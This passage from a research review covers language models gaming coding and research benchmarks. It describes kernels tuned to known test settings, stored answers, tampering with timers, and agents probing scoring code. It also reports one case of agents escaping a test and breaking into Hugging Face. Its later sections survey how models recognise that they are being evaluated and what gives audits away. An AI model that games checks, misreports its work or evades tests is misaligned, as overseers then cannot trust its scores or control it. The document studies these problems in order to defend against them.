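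*Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026) discusses a neural approach to predicting the Mersenne Twister in which the network is given the earlier numbers that determine the next one. The network learns a function that matches the generator's formula exactly, so it is no faster than using the formula. Choosing the right inputs also requires knowing the generator's structure.

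| Generator | Neural network after dedicated training | Classical method |
|---|---|---|
| xorshift128 | 100% accuracy (Hassan) | Four outputs reveal the state (Cook) |
| Mersenne Twister | Matches the formula when given the right inputs, with no gain in speed | 624 outputs reveal the state |
| PCG, 16-bit state | Nearly perfect after 128 outputs (Tao and Barkeshli) | Search of about 4 trillion operations |
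| PCG, 128-bit state | Not attempted | 64 outputs and up to 20,000 hours of processor time |

Charles Bouillaguet and colleagues' 2020 attack on the full-size PCG assumes that the attacker knows the multiplier, the modulus and the scrambling method. That assumption is realistic when the target uses NumPy's default settings, because the software is public.

A neural network would be most useful when nobody knows which generator produced the numbers, or when the attacker sees only levels or questions built from them. Tao and Barkeshli's combined network is a small step toward this because it identifies the type of generator from its output. But it had trained on every type it had to recognise, and it received the raw numbers.

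### Predicting from a prompt alone

Tao and colleagues describe their networks as learning "in context" because the networks infer a new generator's parameters from the numbers in their input. The networks had trained only on sequences of random numbers, so the results don't show that any language model could do the same with a list pasted into its prompt. One network needed half a billion numbers of training data to learn a single type of 16-bit PCG.

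None of these experiments tested a general-purpose model on raw generator outputs without dedicated training. They show that transformers can learn to make such predictions, but not whether ordinary training on text and code produces the ability. A capable model might notice that odd and even numbers alternate in a short list, but recovering a state of 624 numbers by inspection is much harder, and a model that can run programs would not need to do it that way.

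### Writing code that breaks a generator

The 2026 evidence is strongest for models that write code, such as Shao and colleagues' seed-recovering agent. Recent work on cryptanalysis, the search for attacks on cryptographic systems, shows that language models can now handle much harder targets.

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 191 cryptographic schemes to attack, mostly entries from NIST competitions. Each model could read a scheme's source code and had to write a program that broke the scheme. The researchers then reran the program with new secret values, so a memorised key or a lucky guess would not count.

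The models broke between 65% and 86% of 49 schemes with known practical attacks. They may have recalled some of these attacks from published papers, so Fluri and colleagues examined a scheme called AIMer, for which an efficient attack appeared only after the models' training data ended. Four of the six models tested on it found a working attack under at least one condition, which suggests that they can do more than recall.

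The other 142 schemes had no known attack practical enough to put them in the first group. The models broke 14 of them at full strength. Only two of the 14 had a flaw in the design. Two more had incomplete specifications, and the remaining ten had programming errors in the reference code. In one scheme, a function for drawing random values returned a value that had never been set, which filled a public table with zeros.

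When a full-strength scheme seemed secure, most models spent their remaining time looking for loopholes in the testing software. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which tested a real attack and then conceded. None of the loopholes worked, but this behaviour suggests that strengthening a generator can lead a model to look for weaknesses elsewhere in the test.

In November 2026 the Chinese AI company MiniMax reported that an internal model had broken several more of the benchmark's schemes. The model took 0.045 seconds to find two inputs that give the same output in Waterfall-256, a candidate hash function. It also found that the official code for another scheme, KCL, cut its seed short, the same general weakness that exposed the poker shuffles and Joomla's keys.

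### Sound cryptographic generators

Designers often build cryptographic generators from well-studied ciphers such as AES and ChaCha, so attacks on those ciphers are the most relevant comparison. These ciphers scramble their input in repeated rounds, and researchers routinely attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the safety margin. In Fluri and colleagues' tests, the models succeeded only against shortened versions of AES. In one attempt, Claude Mythos 5 ran out of time attacking a version of ChaCha cut from 20 rounds to four.

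Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack on 7 of the 10 rounds of AES-128 that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack builds on earlier work in which the attacker obtains the encryption of 2^105 chosen inputs, so it remains impractical, and it does not apply to the full cipher. For attacks on Salsa20, a close relative of ChaCha, the improvement was less than tenfold.

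Rumours of a more serious break spread in late November 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the result was a theoretical quantum attack, requiring far more than 2^1000 operations, on two newer encryption standards. A panel of cryptographers found that it gave conventional computers no new way to break either standard.

No neural network has been shown to come close to predicting a sound cryptographic generator, partly because these researchers did not try. Tao and Barkeshli leave the question to future work. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), a cryptographic generator must pass polynomial-time tests. In theory, this definition already covers neural networks, because a trained transformer of practical size is one such test. Confidence that AES-based generators meet the definition rests on decades of failed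 attacks, and now also on failed attempts by AI.

Most of the successful attacks exploited weaknesses outside the secure core. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) describes AI agents that found failures in eight published cryptographic constructions. In every case, the underlying hard mathematical problem remained intact and the fault was in what had been built on it. For example, random values did not follow the distribution the designers had claimed.

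## Have language models exploited predictable inputs in coding and research tests?

Language models have exploited predictable inputs, mainly by tuning their work to test settings and inputs that never changed. This did not require predicting any random numbers. The most detailed evidence concerns kernels, small programs that each do one calculation on a graphics processor (GPU). AI models run on GPUs, so faster kernels save a lot of money, and developers now have language models write kernels and improve them over many attempts. A computer can check and time each attempt automatically, but a kernel tuned to the sizes and inputs in the test can score well and still be slow or wrong on other sizes and inputs.

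In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) studied how often Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 do this when nobody asks them to cheat.

### Three known settings and a hidden one

The models worked on two suites of tasks in Metal, Apple's language for programming GPUs. Metal-Sci has 10 tasks from scientific computing, such as simulating heat flow, and most of its answers need to be correct only within a tolerance. Metal-ZK has 12 tasks from cryptography, where every bit must be right. Models have seen very little Metal code of this kind, so they could not copy well-known solutions.

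Each task came with a working kernel, three known settings and one held-out setting. A setting might be the size of the problem or the prime number used in the arithmetic. In each round of the search:

1. The model received the task description, the best kernel so far and detailed results from the previous attempt.
2. It wrote a new version of the kernel.
3. The test software ran the new version on the three known settings, checked the answers and measured the speed.
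4. If the new version scored higher, it replaced the old one.

After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final kernel on the held-out setting, which had played no part in the search.

The score compared the kernel's speed on each setting with the fastest speed the hardware could sustain. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are these fractions for the three settings, then

score = (f₁ × f₂ × f₃)^(1/3)

and any wrong answer reduced the score to zero. Doubling the speed on one setting raises the score by 26%, even if the other two stay the same. A search can therefore make progress by tuning whichever setting is easiest to speed up.

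A kernel has to read its settings when it runs to handle different sizes, so it can also detect the test settings. The task descriptions required kernels to work in general, but only the three known settings affected the score. Those settings were the same in every round, so they had zero bits of min-entropy.

### Why 16 of 53 wins failed to transfer

Gallego completed 65 searches, of which 53 made the kernel at least 5% faster on the known settings. Sixteen of these 53 speedups (30%) did not transfer to the held-out setting. Ten of those kernels were slower there than the kernel the search started from, two gave wrong answers, and four ran at about the original speed. The other 37 speedups transferred, some with large gains.

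The clearest failure came from sumcheck, a step used in some cryptographic proofs. Its parameter d was 2 in all the known settings and 3 in the held-out one. In the fourth round, Opus 4.7 added a fast route for d = 2, which it called "the benchmark case". The final kernel was 8.14 times as fast as the original on the known settings but 0.90 times as fast on the held-out one.

To prevent this, the instructions had forbidden kernels from treating settings as fixed constants. The winning kernel did not break that rule, because it read d when it ran and then checked whether d was 2.

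This is configuration fingerprinting, in which a program recognises the settings used in a test and behaves differently under them. Gallego sorted the failures into four kinds, apart from two cases in which the held-out setting left no room for improvement:

| What went wrong | Cases | Example | Speed-up on known settings | Speed-up on held-out setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search tuned the kernel for the known settings and neglected the rest | 9 | Sumcheck, Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
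| Code that the known settings never used contained an error | 2 | Table lookup proof, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | Wrong answers |
| The method suited the statistics of the known cases | 3 | Sorting curve points into buckets, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| The instructions revealed the held-out setting, and the kernel had a branch for it | 4, all counted as transfers | Keccak hash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4 | 15.7 |

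In the lookup kernel, one constant of about 8.6 billion was off by 5, in a section written for a prime that the search never used. In the bucket task, the known settings spread the points evenly, while the held-out data sent about 38% of them to a single bucket. The kernel for this task had no branch that detected the test, but its method slowed down badly when so many points landed in the same bucket.

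The worst slowdown in Metal-ZK also occurred without a new branch. Opus 4.7 rewrote a multiplication routine that the kernel used three times under the known settings and 15 times under the held-out one. The new version needed so much of the GPU's fastest storage that the kernel ran at 0.34 times its original speed under that setting. The held-out setting never appeared in the model's ten rounds of reasoning. Gallego counts this as fingerprinting, but another grader classified it as ordinary overfitting, which seems at least as reasonable.

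A fast path for common cases is also normal engineering, and all nine kernels in the table's first row still gave correct answers on the held-out setting. The score is misleading because a reader would think the whole task became 8.14 times faster. Excluding the three cases of statistical overfitting and the two with no room for improvement, 11 of the 53 wins (21%) failed because of neglected or faulty code outside the known settings. Adding the four kernels with branches for a revealed setting brings the total to 15 (28%).

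These percentages are rough. Gallego used one type of chip and ran one search for each combination of model and task. Another language model, Claude Fable 5, graded the failures, and a second AI grader that did not see those grades agreed on 15 of 21 cases. When Gallego repeated the sumcheck search, the kernel again became much faster on the known settings (5.3 times) and slower on the held-out one (0.89 times), this time because Opus 4.7 had tuned the arithmetic for one prime and left the other alone. In another repeated search, the original gain did not recur. The evidence for a pressure to tune for the known settings is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact rate.

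### When the instructions reveal the held-out setting

The instructions for three Metal-ZK tasks mistakenly included the held-out setting used in the final test. For the Keccak hash function, this was a variant called SHAKE128, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a branch specifically for it. Its kernel passed easily, but the test did not measure how the kernel would handle a variant Gemini had not prepared for.

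To test whether disclosing the held-out setting caused these branches, Gallego reran the three tasks with each model, once with the original instructions and once with instructions that didn't name the setting. Under the original instructions, four of the nine kernels contained a branch for the held-out setting. All four branches disappeared under the revised instructions.

The number of kernels that passed hardly changed, from seven of nine to eight of nine. Gallego highlights the task based on Kyber, an encryption scheme, where the held-out speed-up of GPT-5.5's kernel fell from 2.31 to 0.68 without the disclosure. But the other two models did better on that task without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's speed-up rose from 0.54 to 2.17, and Opus 4.7 went from wrong answers to a speed-up of 2.29. Each condition was run only once, so chance differences in the models' code could explain any of these changes.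 The experiment is good evidence that models write branches for settings they know about, but weaker evidence that the disclosure inflated the results.

Keeping the held-out setting secret also failed in another task. GPT-5.5 wrote branches for a range of hash lengths, including the undisclosed test length of 32 bytes, a common standard. It tuned all the branches, so the kernel really was about 21 times as fast on the held-out setting. But the test could no longer measure how the kernel would perform on a length the model had not anticipated.

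### How feedback inflates a score

Every result that a search receives tells it something about the test. Gallego proves a limit on how misleading the score can become as a result. Let k be the total feedback in bits and N the number of test instances, drawn independently from all the cases that matter. If B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, then with probability at least 1 − β, no program tried in the search scores more than r above its true average, where

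r = B × √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N )

For large k, this limit grows as the square root of k/N, so quadrupling the amount of feedback doubles the possible inflation, and quadrupling the number of test instances halves it.

The proof works by counting the programs a search could try. A search that receives k bits of feedback can see at most 2^k different sequences of results, so there are at most about 2^(k+1) different programs it could try. In principle, someone could list them all before drawing the test instances. For any one program on the list, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that its average on the test is far above its true average. Adding up those chances over the whole list gives the formula, without any assumption about the model's intentions.

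Ten rounds of search yield ten bits of feedback if each round reveals only whether the new program beat the old one. With three test settings and 95% confidence, r is then 1.33B, which is more than the full range of the score, so the score guarantees nothing. Reducing r to a tenth of the range would take about 530 settings. Gallego's software returned precise speeds for every setting, or up to 1,920 bits over ten rounds. With that much feedback, the same guarantee would take about 67,000 settings.

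This is a worst case, but Gallego also proves that no general guarantee can grow more slowly than √(k/N), apart from a constant factor. The reason is that a program can do better in some situations and equally worse in others without changing its true average. Its score rises if the test happens to contain more of the favourable situations, and comparisons between programs reveal which situations those are. In a simulation with 48 test instances, six one-bit comparisons could raise a score by about 14 points out of 100 with no real improvement. A computer has checked the proofs, except for two standard inequalities, which are assumed.

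The formula doesn't predict the 30% failure rate, because Gallego's tasks used three fixed settings rather than a random sample. Fixed settings are even easier to exploit, since a program can recognise each one exactly. The theorem is more useful for planning, because it shows how quickly a small test loses its value when a search keeps receiving detailed results from it.

### Settings that a model cannot list

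Gallego mainly advises keeping held-out settings undisclosed and choosing them from a range too large for a model to list. The prime numbers used in standard encryption schemes form a short public list, so a program can have a branch for each. A problem size drawn from 100,000 possibilities is much harder to anticipate.

A second theorem makes this precise for programs that recognise individual settings. Suppose a program has branches for at most L settings, no setting has a probability above p, and a branch can change the score by at most σ. The expected inflation is then at most

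2σL × √(p/N)

Adding two bits of min-entropy to the setting divides p by four, which halves the limit. A choice among 100,000 roughly equally likely sizes has about 17 bits of min-entropy. With 2,048 test instances and 128 branches, inflation can't exceed about 0.018σ. In a simulation where the program could recognise every case, inflation reached about 0.14σ.

The theorem doesn't cover programs that respond to ranges, such as all sizes above 1,000. In another simulation with thousands of equally likely settings, grouping them into ranges produced about 47 times as much inflation as naming them one by one. Testing a larger range of sizes also wouldn't have exposed the bucket kernel, because that required data with a different distribution. Evaluators therefore have to vary the kind of data as well as the numbers in the settings.

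The choice of held-out values also matters. In two of Gallego's scientific tasks, GPT-5.5 tuned its kernels for the known sizes, which were powers of two. The held-out sizes, 192 and 1,536, exposed this because they are not powers of two. Gallego also recommends searching the code for branches on particular settings before running any held-out test. This takes little effort and catches explicit branches, but it would have missed the multiplication routine that ran at 0.34 times its original speed.

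Hidden tests seem to help less in detecting whether an agent cheated. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in which they could easily store the expected answers or edit the test files. A language model that reviewed the agents' work was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating, and hidden tests improved detection only minimally. This is compatible with Gallego's finding, because stored answers are visible in the code, whereas Gallego's performance losses sometimes appeared only when the kernel ran under new conditions.

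### Repeated inputs in kernel tests

Common ways of testing kernels leave a lot of room for this kind of tuning. In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol that sets the seeds of four random number generators to 42 before generating the inputs for each test case. They say KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, uses this protocol. The timed runs receive fresh copies of the input, which stops a kernel that overwrites its data from affecting later runs, but every copy contains the same numbers. Khan and colleagues were studying how well models forecast a kernel's speed, and their protocol shows that a model could exploit predictable inputs, not that any model has done so.

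Fixed inputs can also hide unintentional mistakes. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) examines benchmarks that check each kernel on a single shape of input, such as one matrix size. It reports a trial with 15 correct kernels and nine with planted errors of a kind language models make. Testing on varied random inputs caught all nine errors and rejected none of the correct kernels. The testers stored the seeds, so they could reproduce every failure exactly.

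One competition entry benefited from repeated inputs. GPU MODE runs public contests for fast kernels, and a 2026 contest asked for eigendecomposition, a standard calculation that finds the directions in which a matrix only stretches or shrinks. An entry under Matt Suiche's name took first place with a time of 1.2 milliseconds, while second place took 7.1. Suiche's AI agent, Twinkle, made the entry and explains the result in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*.

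The contest software first ran each entry untimed to check its answers, then timed it in the same running program on matrices with the same contents. Twinkle's entry computed and stored the answers during the untimed check. During the timed run, it identified the matrices from a sample of 256 numbers and returned the stored answers. All the answers were correct, but the entry performed no eigendecomposition while it was being timed.

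The shortcut worked because the test repeated a matrix. Twinkle notes that secret seeds alone would not have prevented this, because a secret matrix can also be repeated. Each timed run needs a matrix that the program has never seen, and testers can start a new process for each run as a further safeguard. Twinkle's best version that did the work during the timed run took 29.9 milliseconds, about 25 times as long as the 1.2-millisecond entry. That entry was no longer in the ranking by the time Twinkle published the account in July 2026, though Twinkle does not say who removed it.

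Even the slower version recognised certain types of matrix in the contest and used a special method for each. Twinkle considers this legitimate because the methods rely on the mathematical structure of a matrix, not on a stored answer. By Gallego's standard, the question would be how the program performs on types of matrix not in the contest.

### Defending a live competition

In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe KernelGuard, a defence for contests whose testing code is public. It uses fixed rules, initially written by experts, to look for known tricks, and rejects speeds that the hardware could not physically reach. A language model with access to tools also inspects submissions. Its most confident findings become new fixed rules, which take less computation to run and are easier for people to check.

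Baslak and colleagues tested KernelGuard in three contests over 32 days. Before they introduced it, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacked, compared with 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) afterwards. This comparison can't separate KernelGuard's effect from other changes in who took part or what they submitted. Both figures would also exclude undetected tricks.

Hidden inputs do not remove every exploit. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) added a hidden set of tests and a fairer speed comparison to an existing benchmark. Two language models then reviewed the submitted kernels, and their review still turned up six confirmed hacks.

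### Shortcuts in research tasks

Tests of how well AI agents do research can have the same weakness in their data. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents three machine-learning tasks, each with a deliberate shortcut. The agents tried to raise their scores on a public test set, and the researchers then tested the same solutions on held-out data without the shortcut.

In one task, the correct labels were independent coin flips, unrelated to the information provided, so no legitimate method could average more than 50% accuracy. An agent could do better on the public test only by fitting those particular flips, either by reading the labels or by trying many predictions and keeping those that scored well. Gallego's theorem describes this inflation of the score, which disappears with a new set of flips. AI judges classified 16.3% of the runs on this task as reward hacking.

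The rates were much higher when the public test data overlapped with the training data. In one task, both sets contained records from the same sources, such as a particular user or device, so an agent could look up part of the answer. Judges found reward hacking in 82.5% of those runs. In the other task with overlap, the public test contained near-copies of training examples, and the rate was 72.5%. The average over all three tasks was 57.1%. Adding a rule against such shortcuts reduced the rate from 60.2% to 54.0%.

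The held-out scores support the judges' decisions. On the coin-flip task, the median fall in accuracy was 25 percentage points for runs labelled as reward hacking and half a point for the others. However, the judges had seen those scores, so this isn't independent confirmation. Because the researchers planted the shortcuts, the results measure how often agents use an available shortcut, not how often ordinary research tasks contain one.

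### How common is this kind of cheating?

Most of the cheating that evaluators have recorded would work just as well if the test inputs were unpredictable. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common trick, in 259 kernels, was to calculate with less precise numbers than the task required. Another 134 tampered with the timing functions, and 100 hid work where the timer did not record it. Only 67 (about 11% of rejections and 1.6% of all submissions) stored answers and reused them, as Twinkle's entry did.

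*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports six kinds of hack that appeared during training. Fresh random inputs would not prevent two of them, one in which the model called the existing software it was supposed to replace and another in which it ran a kernel and ignored the result.

Audits outside kernel writing have had similar results. In late 2025 CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, searched its old test records for cheating. It found that on 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 had looked up the solution online three times and o3 once. On 498 software repairs, o3 copied from a newer version of the code twice, and o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem. Random data appears in one example, but only because GPT-4o flooded a server with it instead of crashing the server through a specific vulnerability, as the task required.

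Models also often tried to guess the secret text that proves a hacking challenge has been solved, using words from the challenge description. CAISI found that these guesses never worked. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, although attempts were much more common.

NIST also cites the evaluation group METR, which saw models change tests or scoring code and find the stored answers used to check their work. METR later estimated how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and the result ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how it treated the model's cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested for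 cheating attempted it at least some of the time. Common methods were searching for solutions online, attacking systems outside the test and probing the test software for answers.

The most serious case of looking up answers took place in July 2026. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data sets, to look for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

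*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts past incidents into eight kinds of benchmark flaw. These include answers stored where the agent can reach them and poor separation between the agent and the scoring software, but not predictable random numbers.

None of these audits reports a model that recovered a hidden seed from a test's outputs. Shao and colleagues saw an agent do so, but in a constructed test. The lack of reports from the audits is weak reassurance, because evaluators mostly look for kinds of cheating they already know, and a model that predicted its test cases might leave no altered files or suspicious searches behind.

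The audits also do not describe agents that try many seeds and keep the best result. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds, as in the steadier of the mathematics results mentioned earlier, the best of ten seeds will be about 8 points above the average without any improvement in the model. A researcher who saw only the best run could not tell this gain from real progress, so an agent's report needs to include every run.

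### Do the newest models cheat less?

Some language models rarely cheat in the latest comparison. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each model's results over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%.

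These figures show large differences between current models, but finding out whether cheating has fallen over time would require running older models from the same companies through the same scenarios. The test also covers a wide range of misconduct. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. A low score on the test is therefore only weak evidence that a model would not tune a kernel to three known settings.

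*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished benchmark in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs. The next lowest rate was about 30%, for Claude Opus 5.5. In one test, Fable 5.2 cheated even less when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. But on a separate programming task with known flaws, it moved an unusual amount of work outside the measured part of the program and tailored its optimisations to the test set.

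## Can predictable test conditions tell a model that it is being tested?

Predictable test conditions can reveal a test even to a system that does not know what a test is. Charles Ofria learned this from digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Lehman and colleagues include his account in the same collection as the experiment with alternating food and poison.

Ofria's organisms could replicate faster by performing certain tasks. He wanted to study how populations evolve to withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to stop mutations from speeding up replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, his software paused the simulation, measured the mutant's replication speed in an isolated test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

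Replication rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise again. Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. They had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so the test recorded no improvement, but they replicated faster than ever outside it. This is configuration fingerprinting, as in Gallego's kernels, but it arose through mutation and selection alone.

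Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because the organisms began to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then benefit from the task in the normal environment. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

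Better randomness could have prevented only the original trick, which relied on completely predictable inputs (zero bits of min-entropy). The organisms' later trick, performing tasks at random, would have worked even if a cryptographic generator had chosen the inputs, since they no longer had to tell the test from normal life. It worked because a single measurement could miss something they did only half the time.

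### How well do language models recognise tests?

Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of evaluation awareness in language models in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to tell them apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AUROC scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

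Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, mention several giveaways that Needham's team found, including testing jargon, special tools for submitting an answer, and unusually formal conversation. Needham's team also sorted the models' stated reasons into types, four of which Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, describe:

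- task formatting, such as multiple-choice options or stiffly worded questions;
- synthetic inputs, such as mock websites or simplified variable names in code;
- memorisation of a known benchmark;
- meta-reasoning, in which the model works out from the situation that someone is probably checking a particular ability.

Memorisation depends on repeated cases, as it did for the Atari agents. Formatting and synthetic inputs are generator regularities, because they come from how people or programs build tests. Meta-reasoning does not need any predictable detail, because a request can look like a test simply by being implausible in real life.

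Li and colleagues repeated the measurement on newer models with 746 transcripts. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about a transcript's origin, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated a test. AUROC for the 12 models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6).

Using one fixed set of question wordings for every model, as Needham's team had done, lowered some scores by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. That assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The real transcripts also came from public collections, which may differ from the traffic any one company receives.

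### Does recognition grow with model size?

Larger models are probably better at recognising tests, but the evidence does not support a precise formula. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) proposes one, based on 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion weights. It uses linear probes, which are weighted sums of the numbers inside a network, to measure how well those numbers separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The separation grew with model size according to a power law, so each doubling in size multiplied it by the same factor.

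This result has several weaknesses. The main analysis left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, and Gemma-3-27B was an outlier. Only one of the included models had more than 27 billion weights, so the upper end of the curve depends heavily on it. The researchers also reported the best result from any layer, or stage of processing, in each model. Larger models tend to have more layers and so more chances of a high result by luck.

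A probe may also detect a prompt's format rather than the model's recognition that it is being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) raises this objection based on experiments with Llama-3.1-8B. Benchmark questions usually have a standard layout that real users' messages lack, so a probe can separate the two by layout alone. However, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites work by Devbunova in which probes did detect the context once the training examples no longer tied it to a particular format. Format therefore probably inflates the measurements but does not fully explain them.

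Singh and Chaudhary found that the clues change with model size. They asked six small models to classify prompts and explain their answers, then had another model sort the explanations. In models with fewer than 5 billion weights, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or synthetic inputs. At around 12 billion weights, that share fell to about 60%, while memorisation and meta-reasoning rose to about 35%. A model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer, but a separate analysis of two Phi-3 models gave a consistent result. In the smaller model, 5% of the word fragments in the prompts accounted for about 70% of the signal, compared with about 45% in the larger one.

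Li and colleagues found that the newest commercial model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the highest score in its family. They ordered these models by release date, not size, so the improvement could also come from changes in training.

### Recognition without comment

Models can carry information about a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared internal signals with written statements in six open models with 7 billion to 49 billion weights. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the probes separated real chats from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model.

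The researchers then gave each model 1,000 prompts from the honesty test and collected three answers to each. A grading model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than for a randomly chosen direction in the network.

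Still, when the researchers altered the internal numbers in four models to look more like those for test prompts, the models became more likely to mention being tested. But the honesty questions and the real chats differ in layout as well as purpose, so the objection about format applies here too. The low correlation could mean that models recognise tests silently, or that the probe measures something other than recognition. In either case, a transcript that never mentions a test is weak evidence that the model took the situation as real.

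### What gives a constructed scenario away?

Safety testers often use one language model to invent a scenario for another. In Petri, an open-source program for this kind of testing, an auditor model writes the instructions, plays the user and makes up the results when the tested model uses a tool. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that the auditor sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools, returned obviously fake results or behaved unlike a real user.

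They built a more realistic version that imitates the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. To check how realistic it was, they re-created ordinary tasks from their own use of Claude Code and asked models which of two transcripts came from a test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

The same models could still identify scenarios that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish suspicion caused by an artificial environment from suspicion caused by the task. Better simulation can reduce the first kind, but a task that is rare in real life may look like a test even when it is well simulated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of the sabotage scenarios when it reasoned before answering, compared with 17.1% for the Opus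 4.5 preview. GPT-5 never mentioned this, but the testers could not read its reasoning.

Models may also suspect that they are being tested when an auditor model did not write the test set. Nguyen and colleagues applied a probe to Llama-3.3-70B, and the probe classed between 37% and 100% of the prompts in each of four deception test sets as test-like. They think the set with the lowest figure may have seemed more natural because its entries were short and close to real situations. The probe also responded to real users' mathematics questions that resembled benchmark problems.

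In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) of Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to work with. They paired each audit transcript with a real one and asked a model which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model chose the audit, and 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. The real materials raised this rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in scenarios that tempted a coding agent to tamper with an impossible test.

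The researchers also examined the judge's reasons in one of these scenarios. With real materials, the judge was much less likely to describe the audit as "too clean", and it cited odd user behaviour and artificial pressure less often. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track of. In a scenario where a model could resist being shut down, the win rate was near zero until the researchers rewrote the scenario, which raised it to 15.0%. The real materials then added only 4.3 percentage points.

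Newer models are harder to fool. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two improvements. In the first, the auditor drafts four versions of each step, revises them using criticism from another copy of the model under test, and keeps the one which that copy finds most realistic. In the second, the model under test runs inside real agent software such as Claude Code, although the tool results are still simulated. The table shows realism win rates:

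| Model under test | Standard audit | Audit with revised steps | Standard coding audit | Coding audit in real agent software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

For the real agent software, only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Combining the two methods gave the highest rate for every model in the coding audits, but the rate for GPT-5.5 was still only 9%. In a related experiment with a stronger auditor, standard audits had a win rate of 66% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 12% against Sonnet 4.6 and 3% against Opus 4.7. Haiku, the smallest of the three, therefore usually rated the audits as more realistic than real conversations.

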